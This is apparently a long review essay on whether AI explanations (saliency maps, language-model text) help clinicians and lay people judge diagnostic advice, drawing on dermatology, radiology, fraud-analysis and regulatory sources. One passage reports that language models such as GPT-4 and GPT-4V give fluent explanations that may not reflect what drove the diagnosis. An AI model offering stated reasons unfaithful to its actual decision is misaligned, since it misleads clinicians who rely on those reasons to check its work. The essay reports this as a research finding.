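All this depends on explanations being worse when the AI is wrong. In this study they generally were, so the maps, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlights, were useful without any guarantee that they were faithful. A doctor can't see which of the four cases she is in. Revealing and confusing explanations both look bad to her, but she should reject the advice if the explanation is revealing and accept it if the explanation is confusing. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its explanations are bad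 for 30% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. She will then see 27 bad explanations beside right answers and 8 beside wrong ones. A bad explanation should make her check the answer more carefully, but the answer will still be right more than three-quarters of the time.

Dermatologists have also done better with explanations that combine words and marked regions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that shows both and reports that it raised doctors' confidence and trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, whose balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show how much the words and the regions each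 contributed.

### Moles and melanomas

In the largest comparison, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. *Nature Medicine* published their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, under a new title in August 2026. Each person saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score, either alone or with one addition: a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same label, or a text from a language model. Everyone judged 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong.

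Without help, the lay people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many points their accuracy changed with the AI.

| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, also reports the figures for text, rounded to 13% and 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published version.

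The order of the rows is the same in every column. Whatever made people follow more of the good advice made them follow more of the bad advice too, and text did most of both. The last column favours text only because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. Compared with the bare diagnosis, text gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, the two would break even where

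$$4.8\,a = 6.5\,(1-a), \qquad a \approx 0.58$$

with *a* the share of cases the AI gets right. With an AI that was right half the time, text would lower accuracy by 3.9 points and the bare diagnosis by 3.0.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four types of help. The extra loss of accuracy from text when the AI was wrong was only just statistically significant, and it is based on two photographs per person.

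Lay people were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and for how much it would support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with text still did 11.7 points better than people with a heat map, so the poor text hardly seems to have put them off. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that text made them more confident in their wrong answers.

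The text rarely included made-up details. It mostly misled people by applying real criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text described the mole as asymmetric. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but harmless moles of this kind can also look abnormal.

### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

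Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from scratch. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest when the AI gave its diagnosis without an explanation (25.8 points) and smallest when it added a text explanation (17.7), although the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

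The researchers conclude that expertise protects physicians from being misled, because a physician checks the explanation against what she knows, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but these results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A physician who gets one photograph in nine right has very little accuracy to lose. If she drops her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, the AI has misled her, but her score stays the same. The lay people started near 70% accuracy, so most of their mistaken switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

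A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they got answers right only when the AI was right. But this measure depends on skill as well as deference. Each physician saw two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. If those were as hard as the rest, roughly three-quarters of physicians who ignored the AI would still get none of them right, and would count as deferential.

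Kayser and colleagues asked participants whether one named finding was present, so accepting wrong advice always lowered accuracy. In that experiment, text did mislead people with medical training. The clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested with a biased model were also misled. Expertise probably helps, since the students in the skin study saw the same photographs as the physicians, but that study does not show that physicians can safely read persuasive text beside a wrong diagnosis.

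The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with text explanations (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), and this held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues think the physicians reasoned more carefully because they were wary of the text.

The text came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model well behind those in use now, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model would probably describe a photograph more accurately, but it is unclear whether that would protect anyone, because accurate detail could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

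### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in the skin study gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis first, then reconsidered the photograph with the AI's output hidden. In the end the two halves were equally accurate, both among lay people and among physicians.

The order may still have changed how participants reached their answers. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference wasn't significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group with text. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to deferring to the AI. It could be, but the measure has the fault described above, and each of the eight combinations of help and order had only about 19 of the 153 physicians.

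Other research suggests the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software whose suggestions made physicians significantly more accurate when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped when they saw them later. An early suggestion can keep a doctor from settling on a wrong idea of her own, but it can also lead her to settle on a wrong one from the software. Which happens more often must depend partly on how much more accurate the software is than she is.

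### Radiologists who did better with reasons

The best evidence in favour of text is an experiment that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues published in 2026. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

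Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list. The researchers think this is because visible reasoning lets a radiologist see where the model went wrong.

But the groups didn't receive equally good advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy to 80%, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first entry on the list. How often radiologists followed the advice is more informative.

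| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis (30.4% against 30.6%). It made the biggest difference when the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, and in those cases they followed the diagnosis 94% of the time. This would be surprising if they accepted or rejected a diagnosis by checking the steps. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without relying on the reasoning.

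The statistical checks also give conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. The experiment does show that long explanations don't necessarily make specialists follow more bad advice. It had no group with heat maps, so it can't show whether text works better than they do.

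The list format may mislead radiologists. They followed the first diagnosis on the list 80% of the time even when both it and its justification were wrong. The researchers suggest that five named options feel like a complete set, so people stop considering others.

### Wrong reasons for a right answer

A false explanation may do harm even when a doctor is right to accept the diagnosis that comes with it. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this problem with 136 people who identified birds. Participants named the species on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation, either a text or a set of example images. Some explanations were wrong even though the AI had named the right bird. According to a summary by Baer and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

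This seems to conflict with the skin study, where lay people followed poor-quality text. The kind of error may explain the difference, because Morrison and colleagues' wrong explanations contradicted the picture. If a text describes a bird's black crown as red, anybody can see the mistake, and a beginner may reject the right species because of it. A remark about an "irregular border" is much harder to refute by looking at the picture.

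*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) again tested 136 people on a task with birds. It reports that people's preference for taking in information in words or in pictures affects the decisions they make with each kind of explanation.

Incorrect explanations can impair people's judgment even after they stop using the AI. *Don't Be Fooled* reports a "misinformation effect" in a study of 160 people who made decisions with an AI whose explanations were sometimes incorrect. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which people sorted buildings by architectural style. Wrong explanations in words made them worse at the task, both with the AI and alone afterwards. A trainee radiologist who reads false reasons beside correct diagnoses could learn the wrong signs in the same way, and nobody would notice from the accuracy of her reports until she worked without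 the software.

### Why fluent text persuades

A reader has to work out why the highlighted region of a heat map matters, or make the comparison herself when she is shown a set of similar images. A written explanation does both for her. Xu and colleagues argue that a complete story linking features to a conclusion takes little effort to accept and can create an illusion of understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews research with similar conclusions: people can misread explanations they find very easy to understand, and simplified explanations can lead them to overestimate how well they know the model.

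Text can also change what people see. Someone who has read that a mole has an irregular border looks at an ambiguous edge and finds the irregularity. A heat map highlights the same edge but doesn't indicate what to find there. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may also respond to the assertive tone of text or to its resemblance to human speech. None of these experiments separated the possible causes. Researchers could do so by comparing a hesitant note, a confident paragraph and a bare list of signs that all contain the same medical content.

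Highlights, like explanations in words, can make a wrong answer convincing. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) compared highlights and written explanations of a language model's answers, some made by people and some by machines. Among its 136 participants, "good" explanations of incorrect answers could lead to overreliance and worse performance. When people wrote the explanations, they mostly copied or paraphrased the source text.

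### The stated reason and the real one

A fluent explanation doesn't necessarily report what drove the answer. In the skin study, a separate classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain it. GPT-4V had no way of knowing what the classifier had relied on. If it had relied on a ruler lying beside the mole, GPT-4V would presumably still have written about colour and borders. The text in Kayser and colleagues' study was more closely connected to the system's answer, since both parts of the system used the same internal description of the image. But the language model had learned to write what radiologists write about a finding, and they don't cite a hospital's tag as evidence of pneumonia.

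When one language model gives both the diagnosis and the reasons, the stated reasons could in principle be the ones that led to the diagnosis. Researchers can test this much as they test heat maps, by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the stated reasons change with it. Suppose adding a tag to an X-ray switches the model's answer to pneumonia. If the explanation mentions a cloudy lung but not the tag, it is unfaithful. Kayser and colleagues list four such efforts to measure faithfulness from 2021 to 2024. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues still warned that language models' explanations can be unfaithful to their decisions, and so of little help in verifying how a model reasoned. In their own cases, GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, which suggests that something other than the stated steps produced it, unless the model was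 right by chance.

A radiologist can still check the medical claims in a text one at a time, which she can't do with a coloured patch. If the claims are all true, she has good grounds for the diagnosis, whatever the model used to reach it. But a hospital committee couldn't tell from the same true claims whether the model relies on the tag.

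## What experts say, and what happens in real use

A hospital choosing between AI products can ask its doctors whether an explanation makes them trust the model. These answers are easy to collect, and for many explanation methods they are the only evidence from clinicians. Whether they are useful depends on what the doctors are reacting to.

### What moves a doctor's trust

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues tested separately whether people trust a map more when it is faithful to the model and when it highlights what someone who knows the task would expect. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to accept. For each image, participants saw a heat map and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, then gave a verdict from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (+2).

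The researchers made up the models. They drew the maps in an illustration program, gave them very high or very low scores, such as 0.95 or 0.05, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. This let them show both faithful and unfaithful maps, each with either sensible or senseless highlights.

They also controlled who counted as an expert. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. Both groups learned to tell monarchs from a similar species. They taught neither group the third task, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, because the doctors already knew how. The table shows how much each property raised the average verdict on two of the tasks. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the 36 tests in the study.

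| Task and group | Sensible highlight, faithful map | Sensible highlight, unfaithful map | Faithfulness, sensible highlight | Faithfulness, senseless highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| X-rays, students | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, students (taught) | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors (not taught) | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

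Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether the map matches their knowledge, while lay people base theirs on faithfulness. The finding about experts is solid, since a sensible highlight significantly raised their trust in every comparison, including those on butterfly species. The effect depended on knowledge rather than profession, because the same doctors who reacted strongly to the highlights on X-rays hardly reacted to them on butterflies they couldn't tell apart. The finding about lay people is much weaker, because faithfulness had a significant effect in only one of four comparisons. On the X-rays, neither sensible highlights nor faithfulness had much effect on the students' trust.

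The researchers call the experts' behaviour a bias, but only part of it is a mistake. If a faithful map highlights the wrong part of the chest, a doctor has a good reason to rate the model lower. The mistake is the +1.11 rise in trust when an unfaithful map highlighted a sensible area, because an unfaithful map gives no information about the model. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

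In a real reading room, the doctor normally wouldn't see a faithfulness score, so she could compare the map only with what she knows about the anatomy.

People trained in machine learning are also swayed by how a map looks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of the same kind of network. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second was trained adversarially, using images altered to fool the network, which tends to produce cleaner maps. The third was also trained adversarially, with an added step that blurs the network's internal signals. The students rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

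| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, everyday objects | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, clothing images | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, everyday objects | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Trust rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while the networks became about ten percentage points less accurate. Faithfulness, measured with the deletion test that Rong and colleagues developed, hardly changed. The adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool with altered images, which is one reason to trust them, but participants didn't know which network had produced which map. They commented on noise and on how well the highlight fitted the object.

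Such ratings measure only plausibility, even when they come from specialists. A developer may still need them, since doctors will ignore a display they can't read. Ud Din and colleagues describe a survey in which 97 clinicians gave high ratings to Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays, and a study in which ten radiologists gave low ratings to several kinds of attribution map for prostate scans, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places.

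### When the map is in the wrong place

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recorded what experts do when a map doesn't match their own reading. Twelve British radiographers with the extra training needed to write diagnostic reports each read 18 X-ray examinations of arms, hands or shoulders. They first marked any abnormality, then saw a Grad-CAM map for each image, and then the AI's classification of the examination as normal or abnormal.

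The analysis of the maps covers 144 judgements in which a radiographer had found something abnormal. In 66 of them (45.8%), the map didn't overlap with any area the radiographer had marked. In 46 it overlapped with some of the marked areas, and in 32 with all of them. Yet the same AI's verdict agreed with the radiographers' majority diagnosis on 26 of the 30 examinations. As in Saporta and colleagues' comparison, the mismatch could come from the model or from the map.

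The experts mostly kept to their own diagnoses. When asked 216 times whether the AI's feedback would change their minds, they answered "no" 179 times, "maybe" 35 times and "yes" twice. But in 147 of the 216 cases they already agreed fully with the AI's verdict and had nothing to change, so they were less stubborn than these counts suggest.

Radiographers trusted the AI more when its map agreed with their own marks (a correlation of about 0.58). Trust was less strongly correlated with agreement with the AI's verdict (about 0.37), and it had practically no correlation with willingness to change a diagnosis. These trust ratings would therefore not have helped a hospital predict whether its staff would change their diagnoses.

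The official diagnoses weren't available, so the researchers used the participants' majority view to decide what was correct. The participants often disagreed with one another, so some of the 66 mismatches could be the radiographers' errors.

### Is a good record enough?

Clinicians who respond to alerts about patients seem to care less about explanations than the radiographers did. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's warning system. Beside each alert, the prototype listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, according to one of two explanation methods.

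In one scenario, the first method put the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out. In the other, both listed the right sign but ranked it differently. Neither disagreement troubled the clinicians much. They cared whether the alert was right, because too many false alarms would reduce their trust. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what was wrong with the patient was the staff's job anyway.

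That attitude makes sense for an alert, which prompts a nurse to examine a patient. She will do the same examination whichever factor the software lists, so a wrong explanation does little harm unless it leads her to look for the wrong problem. If a radiologist accepts a wrong finding, there may be no later examination to catch the error.

The prediction was correct in every interview scenario, so the clinicians never had to decide whether a strange explanation meant a false alarm. They expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool, but none of them had ever used an AI-driven one, so they were guessing about their own future behaviour.

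Some philosophers and doctors have made a general argument for the same attitude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had evidence that it did work, and he thinks they should require the same kind of evidence for AI. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam likewise argue that hospitals should rely on thorough testing, because current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions.

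The usual reply is that a model's track record covers only the kinds of case that went into it. Suppose a model has been right on 95% of 10,000 X-rays, of which 200 came from a new portable scanner. That total could combine 95.9% accuracy on the ordinary X-rays with only 50% on those from the portable scanner. A ward that used only the portable scanner would then get a wrong answer on about half its X-rays.

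*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with a network that had done well on test images from the same public collection as its training images, but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The researchers gave 94 student and qualified radiographers three of these examinations each, showing them first the X-rays alone, then the heat maps, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence.

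The heat maps did not make up for the limits of a record here. On examinations that contained an abnormality, average accuracy fell significantly, from about 66% to 58%, after participants saw the maps, and then rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. The participants did sense that something was wrong, and average trust fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 among both the students and the qualified radiographers. But in the cases that the AI got wrong, their accuracy was still 4.8 points lower at the end than before they saw any of its feedback. Many of them read the X-rays on a phone, which partly explains why their accuracy was so low to begin with.

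A record can fail to carry over, but that doesn't mean a heat map will make up for it. It can protect a patient only if the clinician looks at it at the right moment and reads it correctly. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The word "unfamiliar" also has two meanings here. The intensive care staff wanted explanations for cases that were complex or unfamiliar to them, and thought junior colleagues would benefit most. The objection to relying on a record concerns cases unfamiliar to the model. An experienced radiologist might find an X-ray from a new scanner ordinary and not know that the model had never processed one like it. A junior doctor facing a rare disease knows she needs help, but she is also the person least able to notice that an explanation is medically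 wrong.

A record broken down by scanner, hospital and type of patient would answer the objection more directly, and would have exposed the fault with the portable scanner. So would a warning that the current case is unlike those in the record, or at least a reliable measure of the model's confidence, which six of the intensive care clinicians asked for. None of these would expose a spurious feature that appears in every test set, so a committee would still have to test for such features separately.

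### In the emergency department and the scanning room

Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that followed clinicians using explanations on real patients. They report that in the best known, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses.

The original report, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), describes something different. UC San Diego's hospital system introduced the software during the first wave of the pandemic. It used a network trained on 22,000 annotations by radiologists to colour each X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia in each area. The colours show the model's prediction, whereas a Grad-CAM map is meant to explain how a model arrived at its prediction.

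The physicians answered survey questions about 202 X-rays, and 20% of the responses said that the software had affected a clinical decision. Most respondents found it easy to use. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show whether the decisions improved, or whether showing a probability alone would have had the same effect. The survey provides weak evidence that coloured overlays help and no evidence that physicians ignore saliency maps.

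The explanations tested in an obstetric ultrasound study better fit the description of an explanation. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested a model that judges whether a sonographer has captured a good enough view of the fetus to take measurements. The model first identifies the anatomical landmarks that the view should contain and checks image quality, then bases its verdict on those findings, so the explanation can tell the sonographer which landmark is missing. Ud Din and colleagues report that the evaluation involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals. Clinicians judged these explanations useful in 75% of cases, and the outlines drawn around the landmarks useful in 72.4%.

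These results are also ratings, with the same weaknesses. But a sonographer can check this explanation on the spot. If the explanation is that a landmark is missing, she can look for it on the screen, move the probe and see whether the verdict changes. The factory workers could make a similar check with their reference picture. Such evaluations are rare even within the specialty. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found that only 17 of 387 studies had evaluated their explanations rather than just displaying them.

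Ud Din and colleagues also mention a three-centre study in which an explainable system significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound video. There have been so few deployments, on such different tasks, that nobody can yet say how often explanations improve care.

### Fraud analysts and the choice of comparison

Fraud detection is a useful check on the medical results because analysts review flagged payments all day, and a customer's later dispute often shows whether a payment was fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts decided some cases from the transaction data alone, some with the model's risk score as well, and some with the score and an explanation from one of three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or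 TreeInterpreter).

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with no AI output. Seeing the score alone made them faster but less accurate, and adding any of the three explanation methods recovered only part of the lost accuracy. If the researchers had compared the explanations only with the score alone, they could have reported a success.

Some of the same researchers then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They changed the design to fit how the analysts' employer would judge their work, for instance by accounting for the money at stake, since approving a large fraudulent payment costs far more than approving a small one. This time they found no evidence that any of the explanations added value. Their conclusions differed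 so much from the first study's that the researchers warn against trusting results from simplified tasks.

These two studies suggest that a hospital testing heat maps should include a group that works without AI, which several of the experiments with experts lacked. The hospital should also weigh errors by their consequences, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan count the same in a plain accuracy figure.

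### What the law expects of the reader

Since 2016, American law has exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026.

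By "basis", the FDA means more than a feature attribution. It recommends a plain-language account of what the software is for, which patient data it uses, how the algorithm works in outline, what data the developers built it on and how well it did in validation. It also recommends telling the professional when a patient's data are missing or unusual. Much of this is a record of performance, as London would want. In the 2022 version, the FDA added that people making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time for an independent review, so software for such decisions doesn't qualify.

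A chest X-ray model can't qualify for this exemption by adding a saliency map, because another of the four conditions excludes any software that analyses medical images. The manufacturer must satisfy the FDA that the device is safe and effective, and the agency doesn't generally require a saliency map as part of that. Its non-binding guiding principles on transparency, published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, encourage manufacturers to describe a model's performance, its known limitations and, where that information is available, its logic.

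The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts more weight on the people who oversee the system. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one way to help people read the output, but it doesn't prescribe a method or specify how faithful an explanation must be.

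These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

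Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, so a patient whom software placed low in an emergency queue might be able to invoke it. A patient whose X-ray was read with the help of AI generally could not, if the software counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The list's entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud, such as the kind of tool the fraud analysts used.

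Article 14 assumes that a trained person with suitable tools can tell when to overrule the system. In the experiments with biased or mistaken models, qualified clinicians often could not tell, and heat maps seldom helped them. A hospital could therefore give its radiologists the maps, the training and the authority to disagree, and still lack the oversight the Act describes. To check, it would have to give them some cases the model gets wrong and count how many of the errors they catch.

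## What the pooled studies show

An experiment with a few dozen doctors can easily miss a small benefit or show one by chance. To reduce this risk, researchers conduct a systematic review, searching for every study that meets fixed criteria. If the studies are similar enough, researchers can also average the results in a meta-analysis.

### How much an explanation adds to the AI's answer

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis so far of explanations and decisions, covering 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment asked for decisions that were simply right or wrong, showed the explanation while people were deciding, and included a comparison group with either no help or only the AI's answer. Haag excluded forward simulation, as well as experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help,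 because practice with one kind could affect their results with the next.

These rules make the results easier to compare but leave out much of the evidence on experts. The tasks include predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a meal is high in fat. The pool includes none of the earlier experiments with radiologists, neurosurgeons, geneticists or factory inspectors.

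Haag measures each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| AI with explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help (about 4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
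| AI's answer alone (about 7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI alone, experiments with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI alone, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| AI alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| AI alone, explanations by example | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| AI alone, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

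Most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who sees an AI's answer with an explanation does better than about 70% of people without help, but only about 54% of people who see the answer alone. The second difference is an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, and an experiment with separate groups would need roughly 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is one reason so many single experiments find no significant difference.

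Even an average benefit of 0.09 over AI alone may be too high. Haag checked each experiment for flaws such as poor random assignment and selective reporting, and rated 17 as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The benefit was largest in the high-risk experiments and smallest in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The result for the 12 experiments that raised some concerns is unclear, because Haag reports it as significant (p = 0.02) but gives an interval that includes zero. The ratings were also somewhat lenient, since an experiment still counted as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan.

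The pooled data are too imprecise to tell whether the type of explanation affects performance. Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The intervals for the other two types are wide enough to include a benefit or a harm larger than the average effect of attributions. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

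### Where saliency maps help

Haag's average combines heat maps with highlighted words, bar charts and other displays. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) covers only saliency maps for images. Müller found 68 user studies, 47 of which compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. Müller warns against reading much into these counts, since they don't show how large or consistent the effects were.

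The task mattered more than the explanation method. Saliency maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image, and the most consistent evidence was for finding biases. Someone checking whether a model relies on the snow behind a husky needs to know which part of the image the model responded to, and a map can show that. But people estimating someone's age from a photograph already know to look at the face. They need to know how much a wrinkle should change their estimate, which a map doesn't show. In one age-estimation study, maps didn't help, and distorted maps did no worse than normal ones. In ordinary image classification, the few benefits came mainly from studies that compared people using maps with random guessing.

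Saliency maps didn't help with every task about the AI either. They didn't help when people had to work out why a model confused two similar classes, such as the foxes in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

Müller expects saliency maps to help people find something small in a crowded image, because a map shows where to look. He cites older research on visual inspection where correct highlights consistently improved performance. The review couldn't test this for saliency maps because the relevant studies hadn't separated the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI. The later experiment with circuit boards did separate them, and its large gain fits the expectation.

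The maps' effect also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when it was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. The finding for image tasks rests on one study of medical experts and a few studies of people learning to classify images. The abstract of the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), makes a weaker claim, that AI accuracy "strongly modulated the outcomes".

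Müller deliberately included studies of any quality, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. Just six tested domain experts, while at least 42 tested lay people. The review is therefore a better guide to which tasks suit saliency maps than to how much a radiologist would gain from them.

### Clinicians' trust and patients' safety

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. The studies differed too much to average their results, so the researchers counted how many found an improvement. "Safety" here means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI output.

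| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only two of the studies directly measured both trust and safety, so the table's two rows describe mostly different experiments and are weak evidence that explanations usually raise trust without improving safety. Six studies are also very few. If they were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. Both successful studies shared a first author, had 16 and 10 participants, and tested special designs rather than ordinary heat maps. In one of the two studies with worse results, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

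The count for trust has a different weakness. Twenty of the 51 studies had no comparison condition, so any rise in trust they reported may mean only that clinicians rated the explanations highly.

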